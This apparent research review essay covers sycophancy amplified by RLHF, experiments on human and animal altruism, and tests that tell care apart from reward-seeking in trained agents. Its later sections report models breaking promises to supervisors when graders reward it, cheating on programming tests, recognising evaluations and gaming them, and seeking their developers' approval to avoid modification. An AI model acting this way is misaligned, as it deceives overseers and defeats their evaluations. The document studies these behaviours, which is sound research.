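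Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how many relationships suffered. The sycophantic model also neglected the other person in the conflict, mentioning them less often.

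### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. Ideally, training changes the probability of an answer y according to

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)),

where π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. At β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, and at β = 2 to 76%. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% at β = 1, so a model that is already confident of the facts changes less.

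In general, agreement increases if the average of exp(β·r) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimisation a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. That penalty would stop the amplification but leave whatever sycophancy the model began with.

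People's preference for agreement may be weaker than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about pairs of answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gaps were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On mistaken moral claims, however, it was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another, so the result depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. They did not train models on these judgements, so the study does not show how far training would amplify the gaps.

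Rewarding a model for seeming to care can also make it worse at helping. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rules and 36.9% with the suppressing ones. This effect was small, although the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

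*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found larger effects from training on style alone. The researchers rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then trained five models on the results. Errors on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, errors did not rise in this way, so the warmth probably caused the increase.

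Knowing more about the recipient does not solve the problem either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. A carer needs to know about the person she is caring for, but these models also used the profile to predict what the person would like to hear. The increase ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, so giving a model a user's profile does not always make it much more likely to agree inappropriately.

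## What experiments on humans and animals show about selfless motives

A chatbot that has learned to win approval can sound as though it cares, and philosophers have long suspected that people who seem to care are also serving themselves. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that nobody gives anything away without intending some good to himself. His view is a form of egoism, which holds that all ultimate desires are self-interested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, egoism was arguably the dominant view of human motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. Psychological altruism is the view that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an animal's own fitness and raises another's. A mother who wants her baby to thrive for its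 own sake is usually an altruist only in the psychological sense, because the baby carries her genes.

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) defines an ultimate desire as one that practical reasoning neither produces nor sustains. In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together cause or sustain a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. Her desire to go there is instrumental because it results from this reasoning.

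### The sceptical argument

The case against ever finding ultimate concern for others has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some self-regarding goal could explain any helpful act.
2. Behaviour is the only evidence of anyone's motives.
3. Therefore, behaviour cannot establish that anyone has ultimate concern for another.

The first premise is plausible for a single act. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, imagines Pam saving Jim from a burning office building. She may have wanted fame, or Jim's gratitude, or to avoid a lifetime of guilt. But each of these explanations also predicts what Pam would do in other circumstances. If she wanted fame, she should be less willing to go in when nobody could find out. A sceptic can switch to another goal whenever a prediction fails, but then the claim that she acted selfishly no longer predicts anything.

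Sceptics most often fall back on the claim that people help others for the good feeling it brings. An old reply, associated with the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, is that Pam would hardly be pleased to see Jim safe unless she already wanted him to be safe. This reply shows that enjoying an act doesn't make it selfish, but it doesn't refute egoism, because evolution could have made people enjoy rescues as they enjoy sugar, without any earlier desire.

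The second premise is false as stated. Besides behaviour, researchers have people's reports, physiological arousal, brain recordings, and arguments about how motives evolved. With an artificial agent, an engineer can also inspect the reward function. However, researchers learned what many of these signals mean by comparing them with behaviour, so the other evidence is not fully independent of it.

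Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion needs an unstated third, that evidence supports a hypothesis only if no rival could also explain it. Hardly any science meets that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A sceptic can similarly make any selfish goal fit a participant's behaviour by attributing suitable beliefs to the participant. Experimenters can rule out selfish goals only by making assumptions about what participants believe, but they can test some of those assumptions.

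### The ease-of-escape experiment

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades looking for situations in which selfish and selfless motives would lead to different acts. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, which is closer to what Darwall calls sympathy. He contrasts it with personal distress, which includes feeling alarmed or upset oneself. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) states the empathy-altruism hypothesis, that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person who arouses it.

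There is good evidence that people who feel empathy help more. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed this in 2018 with a preregistered analysis of 680 online participants. But an egoist can accept the finding and say that empathy is unpleasant, so people help to stop feeling it. Batson tested such explanations by giving people an easier way to reach the supposed selfish goal. If that goal motivates them, they should take the easier way and help less.

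If a person watching someone suffer wants only to end their own distress, leaving is easier than helping. In 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, over what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine was an actor in a recording, and she appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. She said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

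The researchers varied two things. Some observers could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each observer a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the observer's own or very different. Earlier work had found that people feel more for someone who resembles them. The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks, with 11 women in each group:

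| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Women in the low-empathy groups behaved as the egoist predicts, and most refused to help when they could easily leave. Most women in the high-empathy groups helped in both conditions, 91% when they could easily leave and 82% when they couldn't, a difference of one person. If each of the 11 women in the high-empathy, easy-escape group had an 18% chance of agreeing, the probability that at least ten would agree would be about one in three million.

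Batson's group ran six experiments of this kind, using two ways of making escape easier and two kinds of need. In one, the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even people with high empathy then tended to refuse to help if they could leave. This result is consistent with altruism, because an altruistic desire can be ultimate and still be weaker than the desire to avoid pain, just as w can be small in U = u + wW.

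The experiments rely on the assumption that leaving the room ends a person's distress. Hardly anyone would expect to forget their own mother's suffering by walking away from it. If empathy makes people expect to keep worrying after they leave, egoism predicts that they will help even when leaving is easy, and the one-in-three-million calculation is evidence only against the cruder version of egoism, which ignores this worry. Stocks and colleagues tested the version that includes it in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the suffering out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be easy, so the expectation of continued worry does not seem to explain the results.

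### Disapproval, guilt, sadness and shared joy

Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy leads people to help because they fear disapproval. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. Some were asked to imagine how she felt, and others to read the notes objectively. They then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. In the private version, the notes and replies travelled in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had refused. In the public version, both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both versions, participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, which is evidence against this explanation.

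Sealed envelopes don't stop people from feeling guilty if they refuse to help. In experiments published in 1988, Batson and his colleagues tested whether guilt explains helping by giving some people a good excuse not to help, for instance by telling them that most of those asked earlier had declined. The excuse made people with low empathy less likely to help but had much less effect on those with high empathy. An egoist could answer that someone who feels strongly for a victim would feel guilty about refusing whatever other people had done, so guilt is harder to rule out than fear of disapproval.

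The evidence on sadness is more mixed. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987, they gave participants a pill and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so participants would not expect helping to improve it. People with high empathy then helped less, as the theory predicts. In 1989, Batson's group instead told participants that something else would soon lift their mood. Those with high empathy helped just as much, although they no longer needed to help to feel better. The pill may have reduced helping in the first study by distracting people from the victim, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

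People might also help because they want to share in the victim's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) tested this by telling some participants that they would hear how the victim got on and others that they would not. Anyone helping in order to share the victim's joy would have little reason to help without the news, but people with high empathy helped even when they expected none. In two further experiments, participants learned how likely someone in need was to have improved and were then offered an update on her. People with high empathy were no keener to hear the update when good news was more likely, which also counts against this explanation.

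### Do people confuse themselves with the person they help?

If a helper regards the victim as part of herself, her concern for the victim could be a form of self-interest. Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that a sense of oneness with another person leads people to help, and that empathy merely accompanies it. They measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how much they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

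These measures don't establish the kind of identity that would make helping selfish. When Sophia, at 30, saves money for herself at 70, she is looking after the same person. Two people who are very similar, or who call themselves "we", are still two people. As the philosopher Joshua May points out, someone who really believed he existed in two bodies would be delusional.

A separate challenge is the claim that oneness, not empathy, causes helping. Batson and his colleagues criticised the methods of the 1997 studies and ran two experiments that avoided those problems, in which empathy clearly contributed to helping.

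### Toddlers

Very young children are useful for this question because they have had less time to learn to manage a reputation. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months a series of chances to help an adult. In one, the adult dropped a clothes peg and tried to pick it up but could not reach it. In the matching control, he threw the peg down on purpose. The infants often picked it up in the first case and seldom in the second, so they were responding to his failure to reach what he wanted. All but two helped at least once.

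In later studies, toddlers helped even when they had to leave a new toy or get past obstacles, and when their parents were out of the room. In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello tested how material rewards affect helping. Twenty-month-olds who helped received praise, a cube they could use to work an attractive toy, or nothing. Once the rewards stopped, children who had received cubes helped in 53% of trials, compared with 81% after praise and 89% after nothing. This suggests that children don't start out helping in order to get things, and that material rewards can weaken whatever motive they had.

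The experiment is less informative about whether children help for approval, since all of them might have hoped for it. Their parents may also have rewarded helping at home long before. In 2012, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils narrowed about as much when another adult helped as when the child did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. This is evidence that children want the person to get help and not merely the credit for helping, but the result would look the same if they wanted their own tension to end.

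Experiments on toddlers have tested fewer rival explanations for helping than Batson's experiments on adults. Batson (2009) thought that much of the helping by children and nonhuman primates probably does not come from empathy. That helping may not be altruistic, or it may be altruistic but have another source.

### Rats that free their cagemates

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, shut in a narrow tube. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, and nobody had trained it to do so. Over 12 daily one-hour sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or one containing a toy rat. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, free rats typically opened both tubes and left some chocolate for the other rat.

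The rats may have opened the door because they like company, rather than to help the cagemate. The original researchers tested this and found that rats kept opening the door when it released the cagemate into a separate arena. But these rats had already learned that opening the door led to contact, so they might have continued out of habit. In 2014, Silberberg and colleagues began with the separate release instead. Rats did not learn to open the door when it had only ever released the cagemate into a separate space, but they did learn when opening it led to contact.

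In Cox and Reichel's 2020 experiments, by contrast, rats learned to pull a chain that let a cagemate out of a pool of water, and kept doing so when they could not interact with it afterwards. A soaked rat may be more obviously distressed than one in a tube, which could explain the different results. The desire for company therefore explains some rescues but probably not all of them.

The possibility that rescuers act to relieve their own distress is harder to rule out. In 2016, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats seldom freed their cagemates but still opened a tube for chocolate, so the drug had not made them unable to open doors. Rescue thus seems to require some arousal in the rescuer. The rat could be trying to end that arousal, or the arousal could make it notice and care about the other rat's need. The drug would prevent the rescue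 in either case.

### Mice with an unconscious companion

Helping an unconscious animal is a different test, because the animal can't provide company or call for help. In February 2025, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science* that mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised cagemate, then bit at its mouth and pulled its tongue out. This opened the airway, and the cagemate woke sooner. If the researchers had put a small object in its mouth, the mice usually removed the object. The mice did these things more for familiar partners than for strangers, and stopped when the partner began to move. Neurons that release oxytocin contributed to the behaviour.

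A second study in the same issue, by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues, also found that mice intensely groomed unresponsive partners, which then recovered faster. It traced the behaviour to the medial amygdala, while the later work from the same laboratory linked comforting to the parental circuit.

The mice's actions suited the partner's condition well, which makes simple curiosity a less convincing explanation. But an animal can do something useful without aiming at the benefit, and biting at the mouth may be an inherited reaction to a familiar animal that has stopped responding. Mice also behaved this way towards dead companions, although it could not help them. That fits an inherited reaction, but a person who tries to revive someone who has already died may still care about them. The experiment also does not rule out that the mice wanted the companion's future company.

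### The argument from reliable parents

In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to settle the question with an evolutionary argument instead. Human children need a great deal of care for many years, so evolution must have given parents some dependable motive to provide it. A parent could want the child to do well as an end in itself, or she could ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, and look after the child because its troubles make her feel bad. Sober and Wilson argued that the first motive would be more reliable, so natural selection would probably have produced it.

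They gave four main reasons, and Stich finds the first three weak:

- A parent might believe that her child was in trouble without feeling bad about it, and the hedonistic motive would then fail. Stich replies that fear depends on a similar link between belief and feeling, and natural selection evidently found that link good enough.
- The feeling has to be strong enough to outweigh competing pleasures. Stich replies that fear of a tiger must likewise outweigh the worry about stubbing a toe. Edouard Machery adds that an altruistic parent has other ultimate desires, so the strength of her concern needs adjusting too.
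- Two motives are safer than one. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. Stich replies that backups have costs, and people have only one heart.
- A hedonistic parent could learn from disappointment. If she helps her child and still feels terrible, she may conclude that helping is no cure for her pain, and stop.

Stich calls the last argument powerful and original. A hedonistic parent helps because she believes it will make her feel better, and evidence or argument could destroy that belief. But he notes that the brain also contains belief-like states that evidence barely affects. For example, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, and keep following them even if their theories about grammar are mistaken. If "helping will make me feel better" were a fixed state of this kind, a hedonistic parent would be as reliable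 as an altruistic one, and natural selection would not favor altruism.

This reply rebuts the claim that evolution favours altruism, but it also makes the hedonistic parent much harder to tell apart from an altruistic one. She would go on caring for her child even if it never made her feel better, and no experience could persuade her to stop. Her concern would still be instrumental by Stich's definition, because it depends on her desire for pleasure. Whichever side is right about people, a helper built so that its concern depends on a revisable belief about its own benefit can lose that concern by learning.

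### Wanting as a form of reward

Desires move people to act, make them pleased or displeased, and determine what counts as a reward for them. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that the last of these is what a desire is. On his theory, wanting something for itself means that the brain treats the representation of it as a reward, which drives the kind of learning associated with dopamine. A father wants his daughter's well-being for itself if his brain's representation of it produces that learning signal without needing a link to any further reward.

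A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reconstructs the book's argument as follows. Reinforcement learning theory explains what reward is, and to reward someone, in the ordinary sense, is to give them something they desire, so the theory also explains what desire is. The review objects that the two premises use "reward" in different senses. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, whereas a reinforcement signal can change behaviour without either.

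The theory distinguishes wanting something from having a disordered craving for it. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that addictive drugs make the brain persistently overestimate future reward, while intrinsic desires are tied to the reward it actually receives. An addict may therefore pursue a drug far more strongly than he wants it for itself. A similar account might explain why a compulsive gambler's bets are poor evidence of what he wants.

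The theory gives mixed results for artificial agents. Yoshida and Man's helper with a trained decoder represents its partner's energy, and a rise in that energy produces reward, so the helper seems to qualify as wanting its partner fed. The nursery robot represents only silence, so under the theory it wants silence. But the theory ties desire to a working learning system. A trained helper whose learning was switched off would apparently want nothing, even if it still chose every action according to what happened to its partner. That is a reason to doubt that desire consists only of reward learning.

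### Are coupled agents selfish?

Under homeostatic coupling, a helper feeds its partner because this lowers the helper's own drive. Whose drive it is doesn't settle what the helper is aiming at, so this alone doesn't make the helper selfish. A critic could object that the helper is like someone who gives to a beggar to stop feeling uncomfortable. But the drive is the helper's own only in the sense that it is calculated inside the helper, just as a mother's dopamine and all her desires are in her own brain.

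*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) distinguishes inferential hedonism from reinforcement hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, people's only ultimate desires concern their own pleasure and pain. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, but pleasure and pain determine which desires become stronger. Only inferential hedonism implies that all motives are selfish. Under reinforcement hedonism, a nurse might have come to care about her patients because helping them felt good, but now want them to recover without thinking about how she will feel.

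Sripada (2013), in *Hedonism, egoism, and human motivational architecture*, makes a related argument against egoism from neuroscience. He divides motivation into two systems and holds that the reward system's function is learning, so it is a mistake to treat reward as the goal of every action.

A motive that reward has strengthened may also need reward to last. If helping stopped feeling good, the nurse's concern could fade over the years. This makes her concern fragile but not selfish, because what sustains a desire can differ from what the desire is for. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) take a middle position. They hold that an ultimate desire for another's good, if acquired through reward, is tainted by egoism but still counts as "non-classical" altruism. They also apply that label to instrumental desires for another's well-being. This is too broad for the present question, because it would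 make the paid helper from the first section an altruist of a kind.

So the charge of selfishness is sometimes right. A coupled helper that predicts its own future drive and picks whatever lowers the prediction is an inferential hedonist. If breaking the link to its partner would lower its drive equally well with less effort, it would break the link. Another helper could learn from exactly the same rewards to rank outcomes by its partner's predicted energy. That helper would leave the link alone, because breaking it would not feed the partner.

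### The rivals that remain

In 2011, Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for his results. He quoted Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. The rule requires a complete list of possibilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several that Batson's experiments did not eliminate.

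One possible explanation is fear of divine punishment. Sealed envelopes hide a refusal to help from Janet and the experimenter, but people may believe that God still knows about it and is especially likely to punish them for ignoring someone they feel for. They would then help in private as well as in public. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) mention in *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* that Batson's group had studied helping among people with different religious orientations. The helping associated with one orientation was consistent with altruism, but other explanations remained possible.

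Egoism could also be false without altruism being true. Someone might help Elaine because fairness requires it, with no ultimate desire for her welfare. Batson calls this motive principlism and wrote that there was no clear evidence for or against it. Moral principles are only a small part of the problem, since people may have ultimate desires to follow any of their culture's norms, many of which call for helping.

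Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett argued in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping was rewarded in the past, and sometimes through reactions that evolved because they benefited our ancestors. A habit can continue after the rewards stop, so continued helping without reward doesn't prove that someone cares. This matters especially for a reinforcement learning agent, whose policy may consist only of tendencies that were rewarded in training.

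Ruling out rival explanations can still make altruism more likely. Suppose a researcher initially gives altruism a probability of 20%, five named rivals 14% each, and all the explanations nobody has thought of 10% together. If experiments rule out the five named rivals, altruism rises to 20/30, or about 67%. The unnamed explanations also rise, from 10% to about 33%, so altruism remains twice as likely as they are, provided that it and they predicted the results equally well. To change that ratio, someone has to name one of those explanations and find a situation in which it predicts a different act than altruism does.

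## Telling care from learned strategy in trained agents

Batson could only guess what his participants wanted. The people who train an artificial agent write its reward function, and they can repeat a test on identical copies of the agent. But knowing the reward function doesn't tell them what the agent wants, because the same behavior earns the same reward whatever the agent's motive.

### What reward does in training

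A simple training rule changes the parameters θ of a policy after each action by

Δθ = α(G − b)·∇log π(a|s).

Here α sets the size of the change, G is the return that followed the action, b is the average return, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. If the average return is 5 and feeding the recipient led to a return of 7, the agent becomes more likely to feed it again. A return of 3 would make the agent less likely to do so. Reward affects only the direction and size of these changes. The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so a trained agent can help reliably without representing reward.

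In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent pursues. Reward strengthens whatever led to it, much as a breeder who keeps the best herding dogs ends up with dogs that want to chase sheep, not dogs that want to meet the breeder's standard. Likewise, training a coupled agent to lower a shared drive does not guarantee that it wants to lower the drive or wants its partner fed.

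Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that coincided with the intended one during training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases in which a system behaved correctly for the wrong reason. In one, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In the other, a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

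The reward in the video game matched exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. A reward based on a perfect measure of a recipient's welfare could fail in the same way. Moving the coin around during training would separate the two goals, but designers know what to move only if they have already thought of the wrong goal.

### A lamp that always accompanies hunger

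Suppose a helper learns to feed a patient in a room where a red lamp lights up whenever the patient is hungry. A grader, the process that scores the helper's actions, rewards it for each meal given at the right time. At the end of training, there are three hypotheses about the helper: it serves the patient, it follows the lamp, or it pleases the grader. They predict different behaviour once hunger, lamp and reward come apart:

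| Trial | Serves the patient | Follows the lamp | Pleases the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, lamp on, feeding rewarded (as in training) | Feeds | Feeds | Feeds |
| Hunger, lamp off, feeding unrewarded | Feeds | Does not feed | Does not feed |
| No hunger, lamp on, feeding unrewarded | Does not feed | Feeds | Does not feed |
| No hunger, lamp off, feeding rewarded | Does not feed | Does not feed | Feeds |

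Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and under each, the helper does the opposite of the action listed in the table 5% of the time. Every training episode then has a 95% chance of ending in a meal, whichever hypothesis is true, so after a thousand successful episodes each hypothesis still has a probability of one third.

Now the patient is hungry, the lamp is off, and the helper has learned that nobody will reward it for feeding him. It feeds him anyway. The probability that it serves the patient becomes

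0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

A second trial with the same result would raise this probability to over 99% if the errors are independent. If the helper had left the patient hungry in the first trial, the probability would have fallen to about 3%, and the other two hypotheses would have remained equally likely.

The 90% figure assumes that the hypotheses start out equally likely. A red lamp is easier for a neural network to detect than hunger, so a researcher might reasonably start lamp-following at 80% and the other two hypotheses at 10% each. The same successful trial would then put the probability that the helper serves the patient at 68%. The 90% figure also assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete. If the hungry patient was groaning, a helper that feeds anyone who groans would pass the trial too.

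### Which motives training favours

Researchers have begun to work out which traits spread during training. Their findings could replace guesses about the starting probabilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success.

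In a simple case, each of the agent's outputs either has a trait or lacks it. A small training step of strength β then changes the trait's frequency p by about

Δp ≈ β·p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of outputs with and without the trait. Suppose attentive replies earn 0.3 more than others. If 10% of replies are attentive, the change is 0.027β, and if half are, it is 0.075β. If the agent never gives an attentive reply, the change is zero, however well such replies would have paid.

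*Trait Hitchhiking* confirmed this last point in a small simulation, where a trait that no available output displayed could neither increase nor decrease. Every run used the same reward function, but the outcomes differed with how common the trait was at the start and how closely it correlated with output quality. The formula also explains how a useless trait can spread, because r₁ is higher than r₀ whenever the trait merely accompanies something that earns reward, as following the lamp accompanies feeding a hungry patient.

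Varied training would help keep the helper from relying on the lamp as a sign of hunger. If the helper worked in a hundred buildings with different signals, no single signal would predict hunger in all of them. But van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours any strategy that works across environments, including seeking reward. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training can likewise make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

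If an agent trains for 1,000 episodes in a single environment, a habit that suits that environment gets practice in all 1,000. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit gets only ten, while the strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it still gets 1,000. Working out what the recipient needs is also a general strategy, but it earns reward only where there is a recipient. An agent trained on mathematics, programming and nursing can please a grader in all three, but it has a recipient only in nursing. Variety limited to caregiving would therefore favour care more than variety in general does, though pleasing the grader would still earn as much reward as care.

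Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, an agent might care little about its score today but want its developers to keep using it. It would behave well as long as doing so made them more likely to keep it.

### Tests that change the situation

Varying the patient's hunger independently of the lamp can rule out that the helper merely follows the lamp. Researchers would then have to do the same for his groans, the time since his last meal, and any other cue they can think of. Each pass makes care more likely, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a helper that wants the patient fed may have learned to recognise hunger only by the lamp and so may leave him hungry without knowing it. To find out, researchers could let the helper learn that the lamp is faulty and give it another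 way to check, such as walking to his bedside. Unlike a helper that merely follows the lamp, one that wants the patient fed has a reason to make the trip.

Experimenters can measure how much the patient's welfare counts to the helper by making the helper give up points to help. If it gives up 4 points to give the patient 10 and expects nothing in return, the weight w in U = u + wW must be at least 0.4. If it refuses, w is lower than 0.4 but could still be above zero. The calculation assumes that the helper wants the points, and by Turner's argument, training does not guarantee that it does.

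Experimenters can rule out a wish for approval by removing signs of observation, as Batson did with sealed envelopes, provided the agent believes nobody is watching. They can rule out a wish for reward by removing the reward, provided the agent expects none. Neither method excludes habit, which can outlast the reward that formed it.

Psychologists test whether a rat's behavior is habitual or goal-directed by devaluing the reward. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, researchers make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then return the rat to the lever without giving it any food. If it presses less than before, its pressing depended on wanting the food, and if it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit.

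Researchers can devalue two payoffs for a helper, its own reward and the benefit to the patient. Suppose it earns tokens for feeding the patient, and researchers make the tokens worthless. If it stops feeding him, it was working for the tokens, but if it continues, it may care about him or be acting from habit. The researchers can then make the meal worthless to the patient, for example by letting the helper see that he has just eaten. A caring helper should stop bringing food, while one acting from habit should continue. A helper that passes both tests acts as if its goal is to benefit the patient, although it could still be pursuing a third goal that nobody has devalued, such as its developers' approval.

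### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These tests assume that researchers can control what the agent expects. That is difficult with a language model, which may not believe a prompt saying that nobody will score its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

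Researchers wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, graders prefer a certain style of code. They used a language model to expand it into about 4,600 documents, including academic papers, memos and news articles, and trained the model under study on them. The documents covered what graders reward but not how AI models behave, because the model might have copied any behaviour they described.

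In early trials, this gave an ambiguous result. A model that learned that graders prefer a style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants a feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f (grader wants f) − rate of f (developer wants f).

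A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and it cannot finish the job without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

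| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Neither checkpoint had been through safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used, but they are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes will earn reward. Someone who saw only the late checkpoint with the 9% rate might have thought the model was committed to keeping its word.

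The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models and their training differ, so we cannot tell from one failed replication whether Olmo 3 is less inclined to seek reward or the method works less well on it. Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the effect. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points, while a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 moved far less.

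These findings qualify Turner's argument that a trained agent need not pursue reward, since some agents come to do something very like it. Højmark and colleagues do not try to establish whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

A small gap would not be evidence of care, because the experiments compared the grader's preferences with other people's, not with anyone's welfare. A version of the experiments for the helper could train one copy of it to believe that graders reward it for keeping patients quiet, and that quiet patients are often in pain. The other copy would learn that graders reward it for relieving pain, even if the patient then makes more noise. A helper that cares should try to relieve pain in both cases.

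### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that wants a good grade has a reason to behave well in any situation that looks like a test. In the lamp example, suppose a grader-pleasing helper recognises the unrewarded trial as a test with probability q, and feeds the patient because it expects to be judged on that. Its chance of feeding him rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.9q, so the probability that a helper which passes really serves the patient is

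0.95 / (1.05 + 0.9q).

This is 90% at q = 0, as before, 63% at q = 0.5, and 49% at q = 1. If the helper always recognises the test, repeating it makes lamp-following a less and less likely explanation but never distinguishes care from pleasing the grader.

Højmark and colleagues give examples of this in language models. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted code in the users' style. The researchers picked these transcripts for illustration, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Such behaviour is why the researchers trained beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

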